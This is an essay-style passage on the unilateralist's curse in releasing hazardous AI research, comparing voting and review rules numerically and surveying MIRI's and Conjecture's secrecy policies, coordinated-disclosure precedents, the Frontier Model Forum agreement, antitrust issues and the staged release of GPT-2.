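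An imagined vote helps only a laboratory that has a separate reason to expect disagreement, such as knowing that its rivals withheld similar techniques. Bostrom and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty, but say that imagining a vote should still reduce the curse when holders overestimate how much others agree with them, provided the most optimistic holders realise they are unusually optimistic. They expect the best norm in practice to combine several approaches, depending on existing laws and how easily the holders can communicate.

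### How the rules compare

The table compares decision rules for five holders with independent errors. Each holder favours release if their own estimate is above zero.

| Who decides | Finding worth −1 released | Finding worth +1 withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Any one holder can publish | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| At least two must be in favour | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| One designated holder | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| A majority | 3.1% | 3.1% |
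| At least four must be in favour | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Requiring consensus before publication gives every member of a group a veto. This replaces the unilateralist's curse with an equally large bias toward withholding research, because a single member who overestimates the danger can block a paper that should be published.

A designated holder treats the two kinds of finding alike but makes five times as many mistakes as a majority vote, because the vote uses what all five holders know. The vote's advantage shrinks when the holders' errors are correlated.

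The best rule also depends on what the group expects to find. If harmful findings (worth −1) and beneficial ones (worth +1) are equally common, a majority vote makes the fewest mistakes. Requiring four votes out of five is better once harmful findings outnumber beneficial ones by more than about five to one. Requiring all five votes is best only when the ratio reaches about 150 to one, or when the group gives harm that much more weight than benefit. Few fields of research are likely to be this dangerous, though a group might believe this about a narrow class of findings, such as the designs of lethal pathogens.

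### When some holders don't comply

These figures assume everyone obeys the rule. Suppose ten laboratories have a finding worth −1. If all ten are naive and act on their own estimates, the chance that at least one publishes is 82.2%. If eight always abstain and the other two remain naive, the chance is still 29.2%. Even though eight laboratories have given up their freedom to publish, the risk to the public is nearly twice what a single naive laboratory would pose.

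Partial compliance has the same effect as reducing the number of laboratories that hold the finding. The restraint of those that comply still prevents most of the harmful releases. It also does little damage when the finding is good, since the two remaining laboratories would both withhold a finding worth +1 only 2.5% of the time.

The 29.2% figure also assumes that the two laboratories outside the norm are no more eager to publish than the others. This is optimistic, because those who want to publish are the most likely to object to a norm of restraint. If the two typically overestimate the value of release by half a unit, the chance of publication rises to 52.2%. If they refused to join because they had already decided to publish this finding, it is 100%. A voluntary norm may therefore recruit mainly laboratories that were unlikely to publish anyway.

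### Who should have a vote

The obvious voters are the people who hold the finding. Bostrom and colleagues note that these holders are often fairly easy to identify, but also present arguments for a wider vote. One is that everybody competent to judge the finding should have a say. Another is moral. If two of three holders favour a step that will affect millions of people, and nearly all of those people oppose it, a two-to-one vote hardly seems to settle the matter.

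Counting only the holders' votes can also skew the result, because it leaves out laboratories that gave up a technique as too dangerous. If this raises the holders' estimates by half a unit, a majority vote among five holders will release a finding worth −1 in 17.5% of cases, compared with 3.1% without the skew. The group could correct some of the skew by inviting researchers who abandoned the same line of work. Consulting them would reveal less than consulting strangers, because they already know the general idea and why they gave it up.

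Adding voters doesn't necessarily make the decision more accurate. Suppose 101 outsiders vote and each has a 55% chance of being right. Their majority would be right about 84% of the time, which is no better than one of the five laboratories deciding alone and much worse than a vote among the five. A vote among everyone affected may still be fairer, but that would have to be the reason for holding it.

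Outsiders also can't judge a finding they know nothing about. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues consider a few HIV experts who know how to make the virus spread through the air. Telling the public enough to hold a proper vote would already release the information. The experts could instead ask whether most people, if they knew the information, would want it released in the real world, where it is still secret. This avoids the leak, but the experts have to guess the public's opinion and may get it wrong.

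There are also reasons to exclude holders who would not obey the vote. Suppose four countries agree to vote on a geoengineering project and obey the result, while a fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it would be unfair for the fifth country to influence the others without giving up its own freedom to act. Excluding it might also encourage countries to comply.

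A laboratory that insists on following its own estimate could also be excluded from the vote. Excluding it would not make a harmful release less likely if the other four still needed three votes to publish, because the laboratory publishes anyway when it is in favour and adds no vote for release when it is opposed. The argument for exclusion therefore rests on fairness and incentives.

### Asking peers before posting

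AI safety researchers have turned some of this reasoning into informal advice. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, collected guidance on information hazards for its own use and then published it. The options for handling a finding include releasing only part of it, withholding it and deciding later, and sharing it with a few people to get their opinion on wider release. The guidance also recommends estimating the expected value of an action and adjusting it for the unilateralist's curse where necessary.

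Consulting a few peers can greatly reduce the chance that a harmful finding is released. Suppose each of the five laboratories asks two outside peers whenever it is inclined to publish, and publishes only if at least one agrees. If everyone's errors are independent and no two laboratories ask the same people, the chance of releasing a finding worth −1 falls from 57.8% to 21.1%. If each laboratory asks four peers and needs at least two to agree, the chance falls to 9.2%. Under either rule, the chance that at least one laboratory publishes a finding worth +1 remains above 99.9%.

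The peers should preferably work in different organisations, since colleagues in the same laboratory tend to make the same mistakes and share an interest in the paper's success.

Consulting others can also cause leaks, but a laboratory that would otherwise publish gives up no secrecy by telling two people first. Even if each peer has a 5% chance of leaking what they hear, the total risk of harmful release is 25.5% with two peers per laboratory and 20.6% with four, still far below 57.8%. By contrast, a standing panel of twenty people who hear about every finding would learn of many that researchers had meant to withhold. If each member had a 5% chance of leaking a given finding, the chance of a leak would be 64%, regardless of how the panel voted. Researchers therefore have good reason to consult others before publishing, but less reason to consult them about a finding they intend to withhold.

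### MIRI's policy of silence by default

Some AI safety groups have gone further and written rules. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of making advanced AI safe, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would release these results only after an explicit decision to do so, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. At the time, AI researchers routinely posted their papers to a free public repository before any review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction yet to worries about open publication.

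Nate Soares, who wrote much of MIRI's announcement, argued that it is very hard to predict what a basic insight will lead to. He noted that interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation, which makes the result more trustworthy without making computers faster. Probability theory alone can't recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. If MIRI's insights resembled interval arithmetic, it should spread them widely, but if they resembled probability theory, they might help others build dangerous systems sooner. MIRI could not tell in advance which they would resemble, so it preferred to wait.

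MIRI also wanted its staff to think more freely. Researchers had been avoiding some ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether sharing them would be safe. When MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats, researchers said their discussions ranged more widely, though this evidence is self-reported. Having to decide about publication before exploring an idea may prevent a researcher from ever having it, and the formula for the curse leaves out this reason for secrecy.

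MIRI expected substantial drawbacks from keeping most of its results secret. It would find it harder to recruit researchers and judge whether they worked well together. Visitors and researchers elsewhere would give it less feedback, and donors would have less work by which to judge it. It would also be less able to collaborate with the few outsiders working on the same problems. MIRI expected the policy to speed up its research overall, but outsiders would have trouble checking this without access to most of the results.

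The policy had exceptions. *What I'll be doing at MIRI* describes an agreement between the researcher and the institute that the researcher's own agenda should stay public. The researcher thought a project should be public, without any bureaucracy, if everyone involved thought it obviously should be. This rule requires unanimous consent, so one person's doubts are enough to prevent release. It fails mainly on findings with a modest or disputed benefit. Five independent judges would block 57.8% of findings worth +1, but only 0.7% of findings worth +3.

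In 2018 MIRI said it was leaving outreach to others and concentrating on research. By 2024 it had changed its strategy, and a reader responding to its 2024 strategy update described the new agenda as focused on policy and outreach. It is unclear how much of the nondisclosure policy remained in effect after the change.

### Conjecture's written rules

Conjecture, an AI safety company founded in March 2022, published a more detailed set of rules that July. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the development of more capable AI. The policy classifies every project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only certain groups may know about a private one. A coordinator, at first the company's chief executive, has access to everything and helps settle doubtful cases.

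Conjecture used a calculation to explain why it needed secrecy within the company. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 74%. It falls to 21% if each has a 95% chance, and to 4% if each has a 90% chance. The company therefore told staff to share secret information only with people who needed it, and said it would dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior managers.

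The policy makes secrecy much easier to impose than to remove. Anyone may ask for a new project to start as a secret, and the coordinator normally has to accept. To make a secret project private, all its members and the coordinator must agree. To make a private project public, all its members and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company must agree.

Conjecture's policy gives every project member a veto. If a project has five members whose errors are independent, at least one will block a finding worth +1 in 57.8% of cases, before any outsider has considered it. The rate is lower if colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. Conjecture defended its caution by arguing that a leak could be catastrophic. That may justify a veto over the most dangerous findings, but the policy recommends secrecy for any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable, which is a far wider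 category.

A reader of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* commented that a secret becomes harder to release as more people in the company learn it. In the model, a project with three members would block a finding worth +1 about 40% of the time, and a project with ten would block it 82% of the time. Another reader objected to consensus in any organisation that needs to move fast, and suggested giving the decision to one person or letting a set number of people overrule that person. The same reader expected outside reviewers to take months over decisions that should take days, and proposed that they agree to reply within a fixed time, such as a month.

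Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, so that their staff could talk to each other with more confidence. In *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (November 2022), it reported that the policy bound all its employees and that many people had expressed support. But no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy, and Conjecture knew of only one that had a private one. Developers elsewhere continued to release more capable models. Four months is a short trial, but the result resembles the case of the ten laboratories, where the laboratories that join a norm can't protect the public from the others.

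### What secrecy does to collaboration and judgement

Conjecture acknowledged in its policy that secret work can be emotionally hard on employees, particularly young ones who socialise mainly with colleagues. It considered giving people some open projects alongside their secret ones, partly because a lonely or stressed employee is more likely to leak. It also insisted that access to a secret was not a sign of status.

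*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) is an essay by an AI safety researcher who first supported strict secrecy but turned against it after seeing how it worked. The author reports that people gained prestige by claiming to have an idea too dangerous to share, and nobody could challenge the claim without seeing the idea. Staff who could not discuss their projects became isolated, and colleagues had no chance to catch their mistakes. The author also warns that leaders can use secrecy to avoid questions or punish critics.

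The essay's author says that people have many times described an idea as extremely hazardous, only to find that it had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. The people who came up with these ideas had rarely searched the literature properly, because they did not intend to pursue them. They also had not tested whether the ideas worked.

These are one person's observations, and nobody knows how common such cases are. Nonlinear's guidance mentions a survey in which a few members of the effective altruism movement similarly complained that some groups were far more cautious than experts in the field thought necessary. If they are right, secrecy makes the estimates that every voting rule depends on less accurate. Suppose a lack of outside criticism doubles the typical error of each of five holders. Their majority would then misjudge a finding worth −1 or +1 about 17.5%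 of the time, instead of 3.1%. If secrecy also makes people overrate the danger of their own ideas, most of the additional mistakes will be decisions to withhold beneficial findings.

Letting a small group of trusted insiders review secret ideas would restore some criticism. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* argues that such a group would probably become overloaded, and that the few people who are prominent early in a field are unlikely to produce most of its insights. Albert Einstein was a patent clerk when he made his first great discoveries, and would have had little to work with if physics research had circulated only among professors at elite universities.

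The author would still keep some findings secret, such as a new technique that made training a hundred times faster. They would treat a finding as hazardous only with strong evidence that it advances AI more than a typical paper at a leading conference, works on real systems at scale, is not already widely known, and has no particular value for safety. This standard would prevent many false alarms, but someone would have to develop a suspected hazard far enough to show that it works, which would leave more for a careless colleague to leak.

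## Coordinated disclosure among laboratories, journals and researchers

MIRI and Conjecture each wrote rules for their own staff. If all five laboratories with the training technique did the same, they would still decide separately, and the laboratory with the loosest rules would determine whether the technique became public. Biologists, journal editors and computer security researchers have tried to make such decisions jointly. How well this works depends on who learns of a finding, who decides whether to disclose it, how long publication is delayed and what obliges the people involved to comply.

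### The pause on recombinant DNA research

By 1973 biologists had moved genes from one species into another, and nobody knew whether the resulting organisms could threaten public health. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids that year decided to take their concerns to the public. In 1974 leading molecular biologists published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking colleagues to observe a temporary ban on certain experiments. According to *Trust in Science*, the ban covered two types of experiment, and a later conference refined and partly lifted it. That conference met at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that individual scientists organised it, whereas states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention,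 which took effect a month later.

Bostrom and colleagues cite the recombinant DNA moratorium as a case of a group creating its own procedure for deciding together. Scientists observed the voluntary moratorium until the Asilomar conference, where participants broadly agreed on the conditions for resuming the research. Because the biologists had postponed the experiments and not just the papers, they had no results to leak and did not need to maintain secrecy or know how many people had them. The pause was also meant to be temporary, so a researcher who thought it unnecessary lost months of work rather than a whole line of research.

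AI laboratories would find the biologists' approach hard to copy. The biologists could name the risky experiments in advance, but an AI laboratory may learn that a training method is dangerous only after using it to train a model. It can also run the experiment on its own computers without outsiders noticing.

Once a finding exists, a pause can only give people time to respond to it. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, describes a 2011 review by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity of a bird flu paper submitted to *Science*. The board, a panel of up to 25 experts who advise the US government, recommended that the scientists remove critical details of their method. Leading flu researchers then voluntarily stopped such work for a year while they and government officials assessed the risks and wrote new safety standards. *Science*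 eventually published the paper. The board could only advise, and Wasil and colleagues note that some scientists have said they would have published a paper even if the board had recommended against it.

### The journal editors' statement of 2003

Two studies published in the early 2000s, one on poliovirus and one on mousepox, alarmed people who thought they might help someone develop biological weapons. In response, the editors of a group of scientific journals issued a joint statement in 2003, agreeing to screen submissions for material that was especially open to misuse and to seek outside advice on such papers. The editor, the reviewers and a few advisers learn of the finding before publication, and the editor decides after the review whether to publish it. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the procedures had no legal status but think they may have helped to lift the unilateralist's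 curse.

The editors shared a standard, but each journal still decided separately, so an author whose paper one journal rejects as too dangerous can send it to another. Suppose a paper is worth −1, five journals judge it independently and as accurately as the laboratories do, and the author tries each journal until one accepts. The chance of publication is again 57.8%. Journals could lower this chance by telling each other about such rejections. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, recalls that in 2018 a journal published the synthesis of horsepox despite significant concerns among microbiologists.

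Authors can also hold back part of a paper themselves. Wasil and colleagues describe scientists who discovered a new and highly lethal nerve toxin. The scientists announced the toxin in their first publication but left out its genetic sequence, which they gave only to colleagues who could work on an antitoxin.

### Embargoes on software flaws

Computer security researchers routinely give such selective warnings through coordinated disclosure. After someone privately reports a flaw in a program, everyone who knows about it observes an embargo, keeping quiet while the maker prepares a fix. If the finder can't reach the maker, or the flaw affects many makers, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass on the warning.

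An embargo normally has a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center's policy is to publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, a software maker could in effect veto publication unilaterally by never finishing the fix. The deadline removes that veto and gives the maker a reason to hurry. The finder and the maker also don't have to agree on V* for each flaw, because the policy set the deadline before either knew what the flaw was.

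Reporting flaws to a single recipient also helps to show how many holders there are. The online shop that told the security analyst Himanshu Anand he was the eleventh person to report a flaw could count the holders who had come forward, which none of the eleven could have done alone. A recipient who tells finders how many others have reported the same flaw therefore gives them much of what they need to set a threshold for release. (A high count also suggests that attackers have the flaw, which is a reason to shorten the embargo.)

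Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol to control how far a warning travels. In the original version, a sender marks information white if anyone may have it, green for closely trusted people, amber for those who need to know, and red if the recipient may not pass it on at all. US companies in the same critical industry have exchanged warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers since 1998. A 2015 federal law gave private organisations legal immunity for sharing information about cyber threats, but Wasil and colleagues report that it did not remove all worries about liability.

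### Publication norms for AI

The Partnership on AI has studied whether AI researchers could adopt similar customs. The main difficulty is deciding whom to tell. Microsoft or Apple can fix a flaw in its own software, but a realistic fake video exploits the human visual system, which nobody is responsible for. The researcher could warn people who build detection software, but anyone can claim to be one of them. Checking those claims takes work and invites accusations of gatekeeping. Even looking for the right recipient may reveal that the finding exists.

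For some AI findings, it is obvious whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws that outside researchers discover in general-purpose AI models. Researchers would file standardised reports, and developers would run disclosure programmes that protected good-faith researchers from legal action. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect.

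The Partnership on AI lists several ways to decide when to publish. In a timed release, researchers announce the date in advance, much as in a software embargo. In an evented release, they wait for an event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. They can also set a date to reconsider the decision without promising to publish. Its white paper contains six voluntary recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals.

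Voluntary norms can leave careful researchers worse off. The Partnership on AI imagines an organisation that delays a system until it has found ways to limit the harm, while a competitor launches a similar system first. A conference might reject a paper because its authors withheld their training data, or a funder might insist on open publication after researchers discover a risk. In the model, these penalties have the same effect as a private gain from release. Conferences and funders could remove some of them by changing their rules.

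### Review before publication

Wasil and colleagues propose that each laboratory set up a catastrophic risk review board, with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. Researchers would send the board each planned paper or model release. The members would skim each submission, exempt most of them, and study the rest before recommending full publication, partial publication or no publication. Wasil and colleagues suggest a time limit of perhaps two weeks, and expect three to ten full reviews a year at a laboratory. They also want researchers to complete a questionnaire about possible harms, and to consult the board before a project starts, when changing course is easier.

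Such boards could make a large difference if their members didn't share the research teams' mistakes. Suppose that each of the five laboratories publishes only if its research team and a majority of a three-person board are in favour. If the teams and board members all make independent errors, the chance that a finding worth −1 is published falls from 57.8% to about 5%. A finding worth +1 would still almost always be published, because only one laboratory has to approve it. But if each board simply repeats its research team's error, the risk stays at 57.8%.

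A board of employees is likely to be only partly independent of the researchers whose work it reviews. Its members rely on the same internal tests, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that someone who advises against a release their bosses want may fear retaliation. They let each laboratory choose whether the board's decisions are binding. The Partnership on AI warns that reviewers may also be too cautious, since withholding research can seem safe even when publishing would do good. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, Crootof (2019) asks whether the researchers, their institution, an independent board or a government should weigh the risks, and suggests that different kinds of harm may need different bodies. An outside reviewer would depend less on the laboratory's management, but the laboratory would have to trust that person with its secrets.

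Responsive release, another proposal from Wasil and colleagues, is meant to protect the credit that researchers lose by waiting. The researchers write up a dangerous finding, add a verifiable date stamp and store the paper in an encrypted private repository with a short statement of why they withheld it. They publish it when another team publishes much the same result, or after a set period if they wish. Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century when he announced his law of springs as an anagram, which let him prove later that he had found it first.

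A date stamp reduces the private gain from publishing but does not correct errors about V*. In the earlier example of five laboratories that each gain 0.5 from publishing, a date stamp that removed the whole gain would cut the chance of a harmful release from 84.2% to 57.8%. Wasil and colleagues concede that the team that publishes first would probably still share the citations and press coverage, so some of the gain would remain. There is also a risk that later papers from the other laboratories will supply details that the first left out.

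Conferences review research after it is done, when they have less power over it. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has a checklist that prompts authors to consider the possible harms of their work, and an ethics board that evaluates submissions. The conference can reject a paper, but it cannot stop the authors from posting it online first. A funder can intervene earlier, when there may not yet be a finding to disclose. Since 2021 the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence has required ethics approval before the projects it funds begin.

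### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Several leading developers already warn each other about some dangerous findings. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about serious AI risks. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers weaknesses in models (including ways to bypass their safeguards), threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing their own models.

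The Forum had already tried this kind of notification. When Anthropic published several methods of getting past model safeguards, the Forum helped alert researchers at other companies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. By February 2026 members had exchanged collections of such methods. The Forum's own *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says that this helped them make their systems safer, but gives no figures. The Forum also planned to share materials too hazardous to publish, and to try including other leading AI companies.

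The published descriptions explain who receives a finding but mention no duty to consult other members before publishing it and no minimum delay. This matters more for the five laboratories' training technique, which the agreement does not clearly cover, than for a failed safeguard, which each recipient can check and repair in its own models. If one laboratory shared a finding worth −1 with five others, and all six were naive holders free to publish, the chance of release would rise from 15.9% to 64.5%. The real risk should be well below that because publication is not on the list of permitted purposes. But a forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the members will enforce it.

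### Reporting to governments

Developers can also confidentially brief government agencies about new capabilities or early test results. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum was exploring how its members could share information with governments. If all five laboratories reported the training technique to the same government institute, such as Britain's AISI, the institute could compare their estimates of V*. It could then tell the fifth laboratory that four others had the technique and thought it too dangerous to publish, without naming them or describing their work. If the fifth laboratory had wrongly believed it was alone, it would then have good reason to reconsider.

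The reporting laws now in force are narrower than coordinated disclosure. Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Federal bills that would require incident reports and pre-deployment tests have not passed. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

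These duties mostly begin when something has gone wrong. A laboratory that discovers a dangerous training method and keeps it secure may have no incident to report. Even if it publishes the method, it may have nothing to report until somebody misuses it. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary exchange suits early warnings better, and that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting requirements. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duties narrow, but the concern is plausible.

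The table compares the AI arrangements as they stood in late November 2026.

| Arrangement | Who learns of a finding | Who decides on publication | How long publication waits | What binds the parties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk review board | A few of the laboratory's own staff | The laboratory's leaders, or the board if they let it | Perhaps two weeks | Company policy | Proposed, though some laboratories have similar committees |
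| Responsive release | The discoverers | The discoverers, under a rule set in advance | Until another team publishes or a set period ends | Company policy | Proposed |
| NeurIPS ethics review | Reviewers and the ethics board | The conference, for its own programme only | Until the review ends, unless the authors post first | The conference's power to reject | In use |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Apparently each company | No published minimum | A voluntary agreement | In force since March 2025 |
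| California incident reports | State officials | The developer | No required delay | State law | In force since January 2026 |
| New York incident reports | State officials | The developer | No required delay | State law | From January 2027 |

None of the arrangements in force lets several laboratories make one decision about whether to release a finding that they all hold.

### Competition law

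Laboratories that wanted to make such a decision would face a legal problem. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the development of the most capable models until safety research caught up. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat an agreement to do this as one between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which raises significant issues under the Sherman Act, the main US law against such agreements. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* reports that a new lawsuit accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress.

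AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Enforcement officials are sceptical. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies could use it to keep out competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that any leading laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, contributors were still debating whether safety cooperation needed special protection.

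In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise competition concerns. According to an article on Mondaq, this is a useful model for sharing AI weaknesses, but it doesn't necessarily cover coordination over capabilities or the timing of releases. Members of the Frontier Model Forum are therefore fairly safe legally when they exchange methods of bypassing safeguards, but they would take a bigger risk if they jointly agreed to hold back a model.

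Mondaq advises companies that collaborate on safety to keep making their own decisions. This is sensible legal advice, but the curse arises because each holder of a finding decides independently. A government institute that received findings from each laboratory separately might help with both the legal risk and the curse, since each laboratory would still decide for itself but would know more about what the others thought. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance that could clarify whether such an exchange is lawful.

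### Outsiders and countries with looser rules

Even a lawful agreement covers only those who join it. If all five laboratories have the independent review boards described above, the chance that a finding worth −1 gets out is 5%, but it rises to about 19% if one of the five is a naive holder with no board. Z.ai, whose downloadable models have been only months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum. Crootof accepts that compliance with publication norms will always be limited, but thinks it would still be valuable for researchers to habitually consider the risks of their work.

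Someone outside the coordinating group may be in another country, in which case the most permissive government becomes the new unilateralist. For example, a reporting duty in California may not apply to a laboratory elsewhere that has the same finding.

Governments have dealt with this problem in nuclear technology by agreeing on common rules. In 1974, after India tested a nuclear device, several governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and standardised their export controls, making it harder for a buyer refused by one country to turn to another. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed to forgo them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI developers could offer a similar bargain. Others might accept restrictions on dangerous information, such as model weights, more readily if the leading laboratories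 freely shared whatever was clearly safe.

Information is much harder to control than uranium or centrifuges. Wasil and colleagues mention a printable handgun design that circulated online illegally in 2013, and note that people can download such a file many times before anyone removes it. Export rules also commonly exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public. A company may therefore be able to escape the controls on its technology by publishing it, so a law meant to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading can give the company a self-interested reason to release it.

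### Findings that nobody can fix

Software embargoes work because the maker can usually fix the flaw before it is published. If a laboratory finds a cheaper way to train dangerous models, nobody can issue a patch, and publishing the finding after 90 days may do nearly as much harm as publishing it today. A fixed deadline would force the release of a finding whose V* was still negative.

Defenders may still be able to use a pause to prepare. The flu researchers could not make their finding harmless, but during their year-long pause they and the government wrote new standards for handling such work. A pause after an AI finding might give hospitals and banks time to strengthen their defences, provided that someone tells them what to prepare for, which need not involve revealing the method.

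If holders of a finding can't safely set a publication date, they can set a date to reconsider, as the Partnership on AI suggests. But they can keep extending the delay, and the Partnership on AI warns that a company may present a restrictive policy as responsible when it really wants to protect its intellectual property. Crootof answers that researchers can withhold a method while still explaining what their system can do and why they are withholding the rest. Outsiders can then challenge weak reasons, though they may be unable to check the claims behind them. An independent reviewer with access to the finding could check those claims, and could be given the power to refuse another extension.

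## AI findings that were withheld, staged or released

When OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, AI researchers had almost none of these procedures to follow. The company decided alone what to release, and every other group that built a similar model had to decide whether to follow its example. Since then, researchers and companies have made similar decisions about AI findings on toxic molecules, redesigned toxins and cyber attacks.

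A release that looks like an example of the unilateralist's curse may have another cause. A company may publish or withhold a finding for profit, and a finding that many groups can easily reproduce will probably become public however carefully each group decides. The curse is the better explanation only if several holders weighed the same finding, most of them decided against release, and the one that released it had overestimated the value of release, V*.

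### GPT-2

GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of plausible prose on almost any subject. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong.

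OpenAI also knew that it couldn't keep such a model secret by itself. It wrote that some researchers could reproduce the work, and that withholding the weights would limit "the initial set of organizations who may choose to do this". In other words, it was trying to limit how many organizations had such a model while people discussed the risk.

The company released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, explains that the intervals gave it time to study each version's risks and benefits before releasing a larger one. Some findings made OpenAI more cautious. In one survey, 72% of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Later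 results were more reassuring. Readers rated the largest version 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the third version 6.72, so releasing the largest seemed to add little risk.

Outsiders disagreed from the start about OpenAI's decision to initially withhold the full GPT-2 model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers considered this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. Crootof writes that some critics wanted the company to rename itself "ClosedAI".

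They also disagreed about what the danger implied. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised the delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he later published his own team's model in full, he said that such models were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them to prepare defences. His view of the risk had reversed, but he estimated V* to be positive both times.

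### The student who changed his mind

In the summer of 2019 a student, Connor Leahy, announced that he had trained his own copy of the largest GPT-2, using free computing time from Google, and would publish it on 1 July. He explained his reasons at great length and asked readers to try to persuade him not to.

Staff at OpenAI talked to Leahy for an hour, which he found helpful but not convincing. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then made a different argument, which had little to do with GPT-2. He said that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns. Leahy decided not to publish, although he still stood by most of what he had said about the model itself.

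Leahy's reasoning is close to what Bostrom and colleagues call moral deference. His opinion of GPT-2 had weakened only a little, but he gave weight to how breaking ranks would affect later, more serious decisions.

Leahy gave up less by deferring than he had expected, because his copy turned out to be much worse than the original. He reported in an *Addendum* to his announcement that it scored 43.8 on one standard test of predicting text, where a lower score is better, and GPT-2 scored 18.7. On another, the scores were 109.5 and 8.6. He doubted that his copy wrote as well as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already published. He had announced the release before measuring the model properly, and called this a mistake.

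Leahy had therefore been wrong about his copy, and he learned this by consulting other people before publishing. He still worried that someone could use it as a shortcut to a better one, and that releasing it would undermine his message. But the case is weak evidence that consultation prevents harm, since the release would probably have done very little harm. It is better evidence that someone who disagrees with a norm can be persuaded to respect it.

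### The replications

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Several groups were deliberately limiting their releases. Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted staged releases, and AI21 Labs had released only a version about as large as those already public. OpenAI found these conversations awkward because they meant talking candidly about proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to contact.

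The basic formula predicts less restraint than these groups showed. If six naive holders have a finding worth −0.5 and their errors are independent, at least one of them releases it 89% of the time. Some of these groups were apparently following OpenAI's example, so they were not naive holders. Others may have kept quiet to protect a product, or may not have got round to publishing.

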